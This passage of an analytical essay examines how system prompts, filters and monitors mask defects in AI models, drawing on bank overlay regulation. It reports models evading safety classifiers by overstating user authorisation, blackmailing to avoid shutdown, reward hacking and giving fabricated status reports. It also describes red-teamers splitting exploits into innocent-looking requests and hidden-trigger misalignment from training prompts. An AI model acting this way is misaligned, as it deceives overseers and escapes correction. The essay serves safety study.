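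The underlying failure rate is how often the trained model would fail with the patch removed. Suppose two products both fail in 0.1% of conversations, one with a good model and a weak patch, the other with a bad model and a strong patch:

| | Good model, weak patch | Bad model, strong patch |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying failure rate | 0.2% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 99% |
| Visible failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
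| Visible failure rate if the catch rate halves | 0.15% | 5.05% |

The filter's catch rate could halve if, for example, users began writing in a language that its training examples barely covered. The product with the bad model would then fail in about one conversation in 20, over 30 times as often as the other product. Testing more with the filter on beforehand would not have helped, because another million conversations in the old setting would only have confirmed that both products failed 0.1% of the time.

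Much smaller changes matter too. If the strong patch drops from 99% to 98%, the bad model's visible failure rate doubles to 0.2%. The same one-point drop in the weak patch raises the good model's rate from 0.1% to 0.102%.

Removing the patch separates the two models quickly. In 1,000 unpatched conversations, the good model would fail about twice and the bad one about 100 times. (The formula assumes that a patch only prevents failures. This is roughly true of a filter, but a system prompt can also cause new ones.)

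Anthropic has published figures that look a lot like this example. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1, it sent several models harmful requests in seven languages and counted the answers that helped with the harm. It did this through the API with no system prompt, and again on Claude.ai, its consumer product, which has one. The last column below follows from the other two:

| | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, Claude.ai | Catch rate |
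|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% |

On Claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are practically tied and Opus 5 is the worst of the four. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 is the worst and gives harmful answers about 1.7 times as often as Fable 5. A company that saw only the Claude.ai results could easily pick the wrong model for its own product.

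These are failures to resist misuse, since the user asked for harm each time. Anthropic also graded strictly. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request but then give related practical details. In one case it would not name an injection dose but did describe how to make an injection safer. So 5.33% probably overstates the danger, though the comparison between patched and unpatched results still holds.

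The catch rates also depend on each prompt's wording. Breunig (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and found a rewritten passage on lists and bullet points. Anyone who compares two models on Claude.ai is therefore also comparing their prompts.

### Patches that leave a count and patches that don't

How much a patch hides from its developer depends partly on whether it keeps a record. Suppose the bad model writes 100,000 answers. It fails 10,000 times, a filter blocks 9,900 of the failures, and users see 100. If the filter logs what it blocks, the log contains those 9,900 failures along with some harmless answers blocked by mistake. Someone has to check a sample to estimate how many are real failures. That estimate is a minimum for the model's total failures, because the log omits the ones the filter missed, but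 it would still make clear to the developer that the model has a problem.

Suppose the developer replaces the filter with an equally effective instruction in the system prompt. Users still see 100 failures, but the other 9,900 never happen, so the developer can't log them and can discover them only by running the model without the instruction.

A developer can test the model without the instruction, and without exposing any users, by replaying old conversations. Replays work less well for agents, because an agent's actions change what it encounters next. The developer therefore needs a secure simulated environment to test them. When AISI ran Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards but with internet access, the model's actions affected real people.

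OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a patch that produces a count of flagged behaviour. OpenAI also uses the results to look for ways to improve the model's alignment. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is good evidence of improvement if the monitor recognises both models' misbehaviour equally well, but it might not. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, there could be fewer flags partly because the monitor misses more misbehaviour.

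Monitoring can also show when a model works around the patches themselves. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 evading safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, always in order to finish the user's task. Behaviour that rare would be very hard to find without logging a huge number of ordinary sessions.

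### Fewer complaints, less reason to look

Developers learn of many defects through complaints, and a patch reduces complaints along with failures. Suppose one failure in 100 leads to a complaint. Over a million conversations, the bad model would generate 1,000 complaints without its patch and ten with it. The good model with its weak patch would also generate ten. A manager with time to investigate only one model would have no reason to choose the bad one.

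OpenAI learned of GPT-5.5's goblins in Codex because its employees kept seeing them. If the corrective instruction had been in place when they first tried the model, they would probably have noticed far fewer.

Child safety in the Claude models may be a more serious example of reduced pressure, though the evidence is thin. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported weaknesses in this area and in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had "largely dealt with" them and that it was working on them in training for future releases. In the September card, Anthropic judged that in long child safety conversations without a system prompt, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 88% of the time and Fable 5.1 84%. On Claude.ai, the figures were 98% and 100%.

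Without the patch, the model showed no visible improvement over the three months, while the patched results became perfect. The unpatched decline is within the margin of error, and three months is a short time to change how a model is trained. But someone who saw only the Claude.ai figures would think the work was finished. Anthropic published both sets of figures and encouraged developers who use the API to add safeguards to their own system prompts.

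### When patches interact

Engineers knew about the problems of stacked corrections well before chatbots. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues described "correction cascades" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience at Google. A team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one can save time by training a second, smaller model to correct the first model's output. Another team may then add a correction to the correction. Each layer depends on the particular errors of the layer below, so it becomes harder to work out what an improvement to the original model would do.

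The bank with the energy-price overlay can illustrate this. Suppose that its true expected loss is £100,000. The old model gives £75,000 and the overlay adds £25,000, so the provision is exactly right. The bank then installs a better model that captures most of the energy risk and gives £95,000. If the overlay stays in place, the provision rises to £120,000:

| | Model alone | Model plus £25,000 overlay |
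|---|---|---|
| Old model | £25,000 too low | correct |
| New model | £5,000 too low | £20,000 too high |

A bank that tested only the patched result would reject the better model. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", in which making one part more accurate makes the whole system worse. An unannounced fix is especially dangerous because anything downstream that had adapted to the old error suddenly goes wrong. They suggest building the correction into the original model or accepting the extra work of a separate model for the new problem.

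People often adjust a system prompt until one particular model's output looks right, so the prompt can go out of date just as a trained correction can. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

Old instructions can also trigger new filters. Some developers used to tell the model to explain its reasoning in its answer. On Fable 5, this can trigger a classifier that guards against people extracting the model's reasoning, and the request may then go to Opus 4.8. A company that upgraded to Fable 5 but kept its old prompt could test Opus 4.8 some of the time without realizing it and conclude that Fable 5 was disappointing.

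In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that it had been overconstraining its coding tool, Claude Code. It removed over 80% of the tool's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old rule was to write no comments in code by default. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong. It has since replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Anthropic also found that single requests contained contradictory instructions from the system prompt, the user and other files.

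The lack of measurable loss suggests that many of the old corrections had become unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out an increase in rare, serious failures. Anthropic originally gave Claude Code strong guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If a rule prevents one disaster in 100,000 sessions, removing it will hardly change an average score on coding tasks.

The problem returns with each new model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells developers to review instructions carried over from Fable 5.1, released only two months earlier, and to repeat their tests of how much thinking to allow the model. It also advises developers on keeping caution "from piling up" when their agents hold back routine work or ask for unnecessary approvals.

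A product with ten patches has 1,024 possible configurations, since each patch can be on or off, and that is usually too many to test. Sculley and colleagues recommend removing a model's inputs one at a time to see whether anything changes. Doing the same with ten patches takes only ten extra tests. But if a filter and an instruction both prevent the same failure, removing either one changes nothing, and the developer may decide that neither is necessary. One more test with all the patches removed would reveal the model's defect.

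### Which configuration do evaluators test?

Developers now publish many results from tests of unpatched models. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states which configuration each section evaluates. Mythos 5.1 generally represents the model's underlying abilities, and Fable 5.1 represents what the public gets. For some tests Anthropic also uses a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. As it did for Opus 5 in July, Anthropic reports results for harmful requests both with and without the Claude.ai prompt.

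Sometimes a change in a model shows up only when it is tested without its patches. On most of its cyber evaluations, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 without safeguards, but about equally capable with them. Someone who tested only the safeguarded products would have missed the improvement in hacking skills.

Paired results also exist for at least one kind of misalignment, reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to pass a test without doing the task. Researchers can measure this with coding problems that have no honest solution. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hack rates on such problems with and without a patch, in this case an instruction not to cheat. The instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, a catch rate of 47%, and the older Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%, a catch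 rate of 17%. The newer model was therefore slightly less inclined to cheat without the patch and much more responsive to it. A reader who saw only the patched figures would have attributed the whole difference between the models to their own tendencies.

Other tests were run without some or all of the patches. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without production safeguards and found that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, but this does not show what users can get the finished product to do. The Fable 5.1 results for harmful requests leave out real-time probes and offline monitoring even in the Claude.ai version, so they show the effect of the system prompt but not of the whole set of patches.

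Test results without the patch seem to be missing mostly for everyday faults that a developer can correct with a few lines of text, such as the goblins in Codex. False progress reports are a more important case. In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic recommends telling the model to check every claim of progress against the record of what it has done. In Anthropic's testing, this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks meant to provoke them. The guide doesn't give the rate of false reports with or without the instruction, so a developer who forgets to include it doesn't know how many to expect. Bank supervisors, by contrast, ask for results with and without overlays.

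Outside evaluators often have less choice about what they test. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a prompt in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only an entry in a separate log showed the switch. Through the API, the evaluator got a refusal and could either count the task as a failure or retry it on Opus 4.8.

These choices can change the score a lot. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the classifiers flag 20 of them. Fable 5 solves 72 of the remaining 80, and Opus 4.8 solves 12 of the 20 flagged tasks. The evaluator can report 90% by leaving out the flagged tasks, 72% by counting them as failures, or 84% by including Opus 4.8's answers. The evaluator cannot measure what Fable 5 would have scored on all 100 tasks if none had been flagged.

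Evaluators may be unable to tell when a patch has acted. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz describes a safeguard that Anthropic originally intended to be invisible. When a user wanted help developing frontier AI models, the system would limit the model's effectiveness, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the system card, but an evaluator measuring this ability would have recorded a low score with no way to tell which answers the safeguard had affected. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within 48 hours.

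To assess the most serious risks, Anthropic gives selected outside evaluators a version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests, a version without that training, or both. It also pays outsiders to attack the finished product. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers succeeded by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic's policy permitted each request to Fable 5.1, so the filter allowed them all and its log would record no failures.

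Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair, again a public Fable and a restricted Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews tests of the new model by AISI and the evaluation group METR. Most people who run public benchmarks will presumably test Fable.

### Looking for a defect that nobody has described

Testing a model without its patches works when the tester knows which behaviour to count. If nobody has thought to look for a behaviour, removing the patches may not reveal it, particularly if the model has learned to conceal it.

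In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted such a defect in a model to test whether auditors could find it. Reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, sometimes have odd biases. One bias in the experiment favoured a non-standard style for naming variables in Python code. The researchers trained a model to exploit these biases and then trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, building the model took months.

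Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them had its weights and samples of its training data, and could question the model, study its internal workings with tools and search the data. Shah and colleagues report that several teams identified the hidden objective and the biases behind it, but relied heavily on the training data to do so. The fourth team, which did not have the data, did not identify the objective.

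That team's position was closest to an outside evaluator's, who rarely sees a commercial model's training data. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, so it can't show how often such an audit would succeed. It does show that auditors may still be far from understanding a model after its patches are removed.

Later researchers automated the audits so they could run many more. An AI agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, using chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals.

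In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat, in which it could also write the model's system prompt.

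The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote many text fragments, and the audited model had to continue them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Users of a finished chat product generally can't make the model do this or replace its system prompt, so they would have had trouble running even the simpler audit.

Results also varied widely around the average. The text-continuation tool found over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. Its advantage largely disappeared when models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had then received the stronger training against confession. Some defects, such as flattery, were easy to find because they appeared in ordinary answers.

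Tools that examine a model's internals raised success on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the other models, they did little or made things worse. This limited benefit fits the 2025 experiment, where the training data seems to have mattered more than the weights. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would presumably do better with all of these tools.

Narrow defects are especially hard to find from outside. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular person or organisation in limited circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models failed to detect this unless they knew whom the model served. Even then, the results were unclear. The trained models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of 20 conversations, depending on the model, but the smallest model without this training also gave loyal-looking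 answers 70% of the time.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviours. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the examples do not have to resemble it closely. So far the method has worked only in controlled settings, on defects that researchers planted, and nobody has compared it thoroughly with other kinds of audit. It also requires changing the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but would need the developer's help to use it on a closed model.

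## Whether retraining removes the defect a patch covers

If a developer removes a patch and the defect is still there, the obvious next step is to retrain the model. Like a patch, retraining may correct the defect only in the situations that somebody thought to test, even though people tend to think of it as the deeper repair. The model then passes its tests without any patch but still has most of the defect.

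A developer can retrain in two ways. It can find whatever taught the model the bad behaviour, such as a faulty reward, and leave that out of the next training run. Or it can train the existing model further on examples of good behaviour, without knowing where the bad behaviour came from.

### Removing a cause

OpenAI removed a cause of the habit when it dropped the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the creature words out of its training data. In principle, this is the most convincing kind of repair, because a model that never learns a habit does not have it in any product. It is also slow and came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI expected the change to make goblins less likely, but its account gives no count from a model trained afterwards. The best evidence would be a count taken with no system prompt, because OpenAI had also changed its products' prompts, which could lower the count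 too.

Other defects may not come from a faulty reward. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the harmful behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training in skills. The third possibility is that the safety training left a gap, because nearly all of it for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats. When the model was working on its own with tools, it may have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

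They favour the gap as the explanation. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. One would expect this if the safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character and not to AIs in general. They also note that misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if that training were the cause. This is weaker evidence, since the run they describe used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness and so can't rule out a bad influence from training in other skills.

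If there was a gap, Anthropic had to add something to the training because it had nothing to delete, and what it added mattered a great deal.

### Training on examples of the failure

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to the ones in their tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of these dilemmas and kept the answers in which the model behaved well, but training on them reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

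Next they changed the answers by adding an instruction to the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and having the model answer the dilemmas again. They then deleted the instruction and trained the model on the new answers, which discussed the ethics of the situation more often. The instruction was in effect a runtime patch, and the model kept much of the improvement without it.

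| Training data added | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The data in the last row are the least like the tests. In each example, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and no opportunity to do either itself. Training on these data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and without that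 step the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, which the training data did not imitate. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Models that Anthropic had already released showed the same difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

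One reason may be that a set of examples is compatible with many rules. A model trained on a thousand stories in which an AI refuses to blackmail an engineer could learn that it shouldn't harm people to protect itself, or only that it should refuse when an email mentions an affair. Both rules fit the examples perfectly, but an explanation of why blackmail is wrong makes the model more likely to learn the first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They trained models on documents about the intended behaviour before ordinary training on examples, and found that two models given identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed, so a dataset that repairs one model may not repair another.

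Training on documents can also reduce the original defect. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, as did Opus 4.5. Perhaps some of the training taught them facts about a character they did not fully adopt.

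Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but they have evidently not been enough, because Mythos 5 came later and still attacked real systems during security tests. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models and now spends much of its time finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. His statement is consistent with the results from May, which showed that good generalization was possible with the right data, but it suggests that developers should not expect it by default.

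Narrow retraining may hide a defect even better than a patch does. Anyone with access to the model can delete a system prompt and see what the model does without it. A change to the weights can be undone only if the developer has kept the earlier version, and even then, comparing the two versions would show a big improvement on the tested cases. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still think it sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the tested situations are more or less the whole defect.

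### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contain bad behaviour, because they can't find all of it or need the data for something else. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a chat model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security holes, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by calling for humanity to be enslaved. They called this emergent misalignment.

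Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the spread. During training, the developer puts the bad examples after a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, for example by describing the model as a malicious assistant, and then leaves that prompt out of the product. In the earlier notation, training makes bad answers likely under p(y | s, x; θ), and the developer hopes they stay unlikely under p(y | x; θ). Inoculation prompting is the reverse of a corrective system prompt, which is present in the product and often absent from training.

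This could work for two reasons. The prompt may already account for the bad answers, so that training does little to change the model's general behaviour. Or the model may become just as misaligned as it would have without the prompt, but learn to show it only when the prompt is present.

A researcher tested this in 2026 by training copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on bad medical advice, with a different system prompt for each copy. The researcher then asked 41 questions unrelated to medicine and posted the results on an online forum. The copy trained with no added prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time. The copy trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did so 3.6% of the time, about the same as the original model's 3.7%. For a copy whose training prompt contained only irrelevant facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes, the rate was 14.3%.

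The researcher then restored the training prompts, using a smaller set of eight questions, and gave the original model the same prompts as a control:

| Prompt used in training | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Original model with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious assistant | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

Telling the model to be evil had the same effect on a copy that had never seen the bad advice (last column), so the first row is not evidence of hidden misalignment. The irrelevant fact, by contrast, had become a trigger for misaligned answers. Four other short factual statements that the model had never seen in training, including one about the Sahara, produced misaligned answers 17% to 24% of the time. The original model gave none in about 700 answers to each statement. An instruction to use complete sentences did not trigger misaligned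 answers.

This matters because many system prompts contain facts, such as today's date or, in Claude 4's case, the winner of an election. A developer who tested the model with the irrelevant-fact switch on those eight questions and no system prompt would see almost no misbehaviour, and the finished product's ordinary system prompt could then trigger it. People usually worry that the unpatched model is worse than the product. Here the product could be worse, so testing only the bare model would not be enough either.

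The researcher also looked for an internal trace of the misalignment. They averaged the numbers that the misaligned copy computes at one layer of the network and subtracted the original model's averages. The difference gives a direction along which other copies can be measured. This direction has some causal effect, since removing it cut the misaligned copy's bad answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%. Copies trained with an added prompt scored fairly low on this measure without the prompt, but restoring it moved them about halfway back towards the misaligned copy, relative to a model trained on correct medical advice.

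The model trained on correct advice behaved normally but still lay 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one. Much of that direction therefore seems to reflect medical training in general, and a trace along it does not prove a hidden bad intention. The evidence that the copy trained with the malicious prompt kept the narrow lesson is clearer. Its similarity to the bad medical advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.048 without the prompt and 0.787 with it, though some of that rise may again come from being told to be evil.

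Another forum experiment in 2026 used a nonsense phrase, "FLAMINGO BURRITO", as the training prompt. Without the phrase, the model behaved almost normally on subjects other than medicine, but with it the model was as misaligned as one trained with no such prompt. It gave bad medical advice with or without the phrase. A true inoculation prompt, which asked for harmful medical advice, left no significant misalignment of any kind in this experiment. The researcher trained only one model for each prompt, so small differences between them mean little.

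Defenders of inoculation prompting can reasonably reply that these results mostly concern prompts that nobody should use. Where the prompt honestly described the bad behaviour, neither experiment found broad misbehaviour beyond what the same prompt would cause in an untrained model. Someone who can write "you are evil" into the system prompt gains nothing from the inoculation. The realistic alternative is often training on the same data with no added prompt, which gave by far the worst result. These are small studies of small models, both trained on bad medical advice, and larger models may behave differently. Still, they show that a change to the weights can leave a defect in place and make it conditional, much as a system prompt does.

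### Repairing failures that someone can measure

The best evidence that retraining can work more broadly comes from experiments in which AI agents did the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about half an hour of training on a single processor per attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

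Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. With two benchmarks, this is the square root of the product of the two shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one and none on the other would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 45%. The geometric mean therefore favors methods that work across different versions of a failure.

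According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held in simulated conversations, where another AI invented new situations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Repairs seem to spread further when the developer does not aim at a single test, which fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues.

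Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best methods beat them on all seven failures that the humans tackled. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, it suggests that retraining against a known failure is becoming cheap. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average, and each agent cost around $4 an hour for the AI itself.

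In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but the agent was optimizing the same kind of simulated conversations that produced the score, whereas in the small-model experiments those conversations were an independent check.

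These repairs require someone to have described the failure and found a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot repair a failure that is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### When a patch is the better choice

The retrained models also scored lower on a test of following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop on its own was within the margin of error, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The cases are not fully independent, because several used the same model, but the pattern is probably real. A model that follows instructions less well will also follow corrective system prompts less well, so repairing one defect could lower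 the catch rate of the prompts that cover others.

Chen and colleagues warn that correcting one failure can make another worse, so they had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once. Retraining also made GPT-4o sycophantic. A bad system prompt can do harm too, as Grok's did, but a developer can delete it and get back exactly the same model as before. The ECB prefers an overlay to a poorly supported change in a bank's loss model for a similar reason.

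Patches are also faster to deploy, as OpenAI's stopgap for GPT-4o showed. Training a small model for half an hour is not much slower than editing a prompt. But the developer of a leading model has to test new weights for every use, since retraining could affect any use, while a new line in one product's prompt needs testing only in that product.

A written prompt is also easier to understand than a change to the weights, since nobody can recover 2,400 training examples from a finished model by reading its weights. Unreadable prefixes like those of Arif and colleagues lack this advantage, as do prompts that a company keeps secret from outsiders.

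For a quirk like the goblins, or a fault that only one product brings out, a patch may be enough. The case for relying on a patch alone is much weaker for a tendency to deceive users or work around restrictions, which can appear in any product and in situations nobody has tested. A good repair would have to work in those situations too. Training on principles and varied examples has the best record so far, but it would be unwise to remove the patch after retraining until the developer has evidence that the retraining worked outside the cases it used.

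## Rules for recording, testing and retiring patches

In May 2023, after auditors had reported overlays that had not gone through the usual controls, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23). It sets out how the PRA expects UK banks to manage their models and includes detailed rules for overlays. An AI developer could apply most of these rules to runtime patches with few changes, but some depend on features of lending that AI lacks.

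### Reasons, reviews and removal

A bank should keep an inventory of its models that lists each model's purpose, known limitations, outstanding repairs and the people responsible for validating it. When the bank adds an overlay, it should record why and show a clear link between the overlay and a particular limitation of the model.

This rule transfers easily to AI. A developer knows why it is adding a line to a system prompt when it adds it, but after a few years and some staff changes, it may have to guess at the reason if it kept no register. Outsiders are already guessing why Anthropic dropped Claude's letter-counting instruction.

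Banks should also show decision-makers the results with and without the overlay. A board that sees £75,000 next to £100,000 can ask about the £25,000 difference. The AI equivalent is testing the model with and without the patch. This takes more work, because a developer has to run the model twice, while a bank gets both figures from one calculation.

In the 2025 letter, Bailey encouraged banks to monitor results before and after overlays for separate groups of borrowers, and not only in total. Developers have the same reason to do this. Suppose a coding agent gives false progress reports in 2% of sessions, and an instruction prevents most of them in short sessions but fewer in long ones:

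| | Short sessions | Long sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Failure rate without the instruction | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Failure rate with the instruction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.21% |

Users get false reports 12 times as often in long sessions as in short ones, even though the last column looks good. Long sessions make up a tenth of use but account for more than half of the remaining failures.

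An independent reviewer should examine every overlay, and larger overlays in more depth. The reviewer checks whether the overlay still suits the loans, whether the data and reasoning behind it are sound, and whether the result is plausible. The review must also include root-cause analysis to find out whether the model has a serious deficiency that needs repair.

A developer could easily arrange most of this. Someone who did not write the system prompt can check whether each line still has a purpose, and can spend less time on a patch for goblin mentions than on one for sabotage. Root-cause analysis is harder for language models than for loan-loss models, because nobody chooses a language model's individual weights the way people choose the variables in a loan-loss model. OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to a reward by examining its training records, and in Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment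 the one team without the training data failed to find the planted objective. An outside reviewer would therefore need training records and data as well as the prompt and the finished model.

SS1/23 also expects a bank to write down how it will decide when to reduce or remove an overlay. For an AI patch, the developer has to choose a test and a number. Suppose it will delete an instruction once the unpatched model fails in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If it runs n test conversations and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p when:

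(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

For one in 1,000, that means about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and for one in a million, about three million. The formula also requires that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Prolonged use of an overlay at a bank should trigger validation and repair. A time limit suits banks, which keep their models for years, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two months after Fable 5.1, so an AI model might be replaced before it reached a 12-month limit. The next release would be a better trigger for AI. If a developer wants to carry a corrective instruction over to a new model, somebody should have to find out why the new model still needs it. Claude's instructions about bullet points would have triggered such an investigation by Claude 4.

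A bank also needs a process for checking whether large overlays, or repeated overlays for the same limitation, are signs of a flawed model that it should recalibrate or rebuild. This is probably the most valuable of the rules for AI, but it is hard to apply because someone must first decide which patches correct the same limitation. Anthropic grouped most of the cases of unintended action it reported in October as "persistence". Without that grouping, a developer could have written a separate patch for each kind of action, with its own reason and removal date, and never noticed a recurring problem.

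### Telling the people who share the model

When a bank adjusts a model that supplies inputs to other models, it should assess the effect on those models and tell their owners and users. For AI, the rule should also require the developer to warn everyone who builds on the model about the defect as well as the patch. A patch usually stays in one product, but the defect is present wherever the weights are used, as with GPT-6.2's failure to report obstacles.

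Under SS1/23, a bank remains responsible for a model it buys from a vendor and should check how well the model works on its own customers. It seems fair to expect the same of a company that offers another developer's language model to the public, provided the developer has told it what to test for.

### Conditions a patch has been tested in

A model's operating boundaries are the range of data that its builders used to estimate it. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to assume that a model is riskier outside that range. For example, a model built on years of low inflation may be unreliable when inflation is high. Bailey found that some banks set boundaries for every new model, checked whether current and forecast conditions fell inside them, and tested how the model responded to more extreme inputs. Other banks had no such process and no plans to create one.

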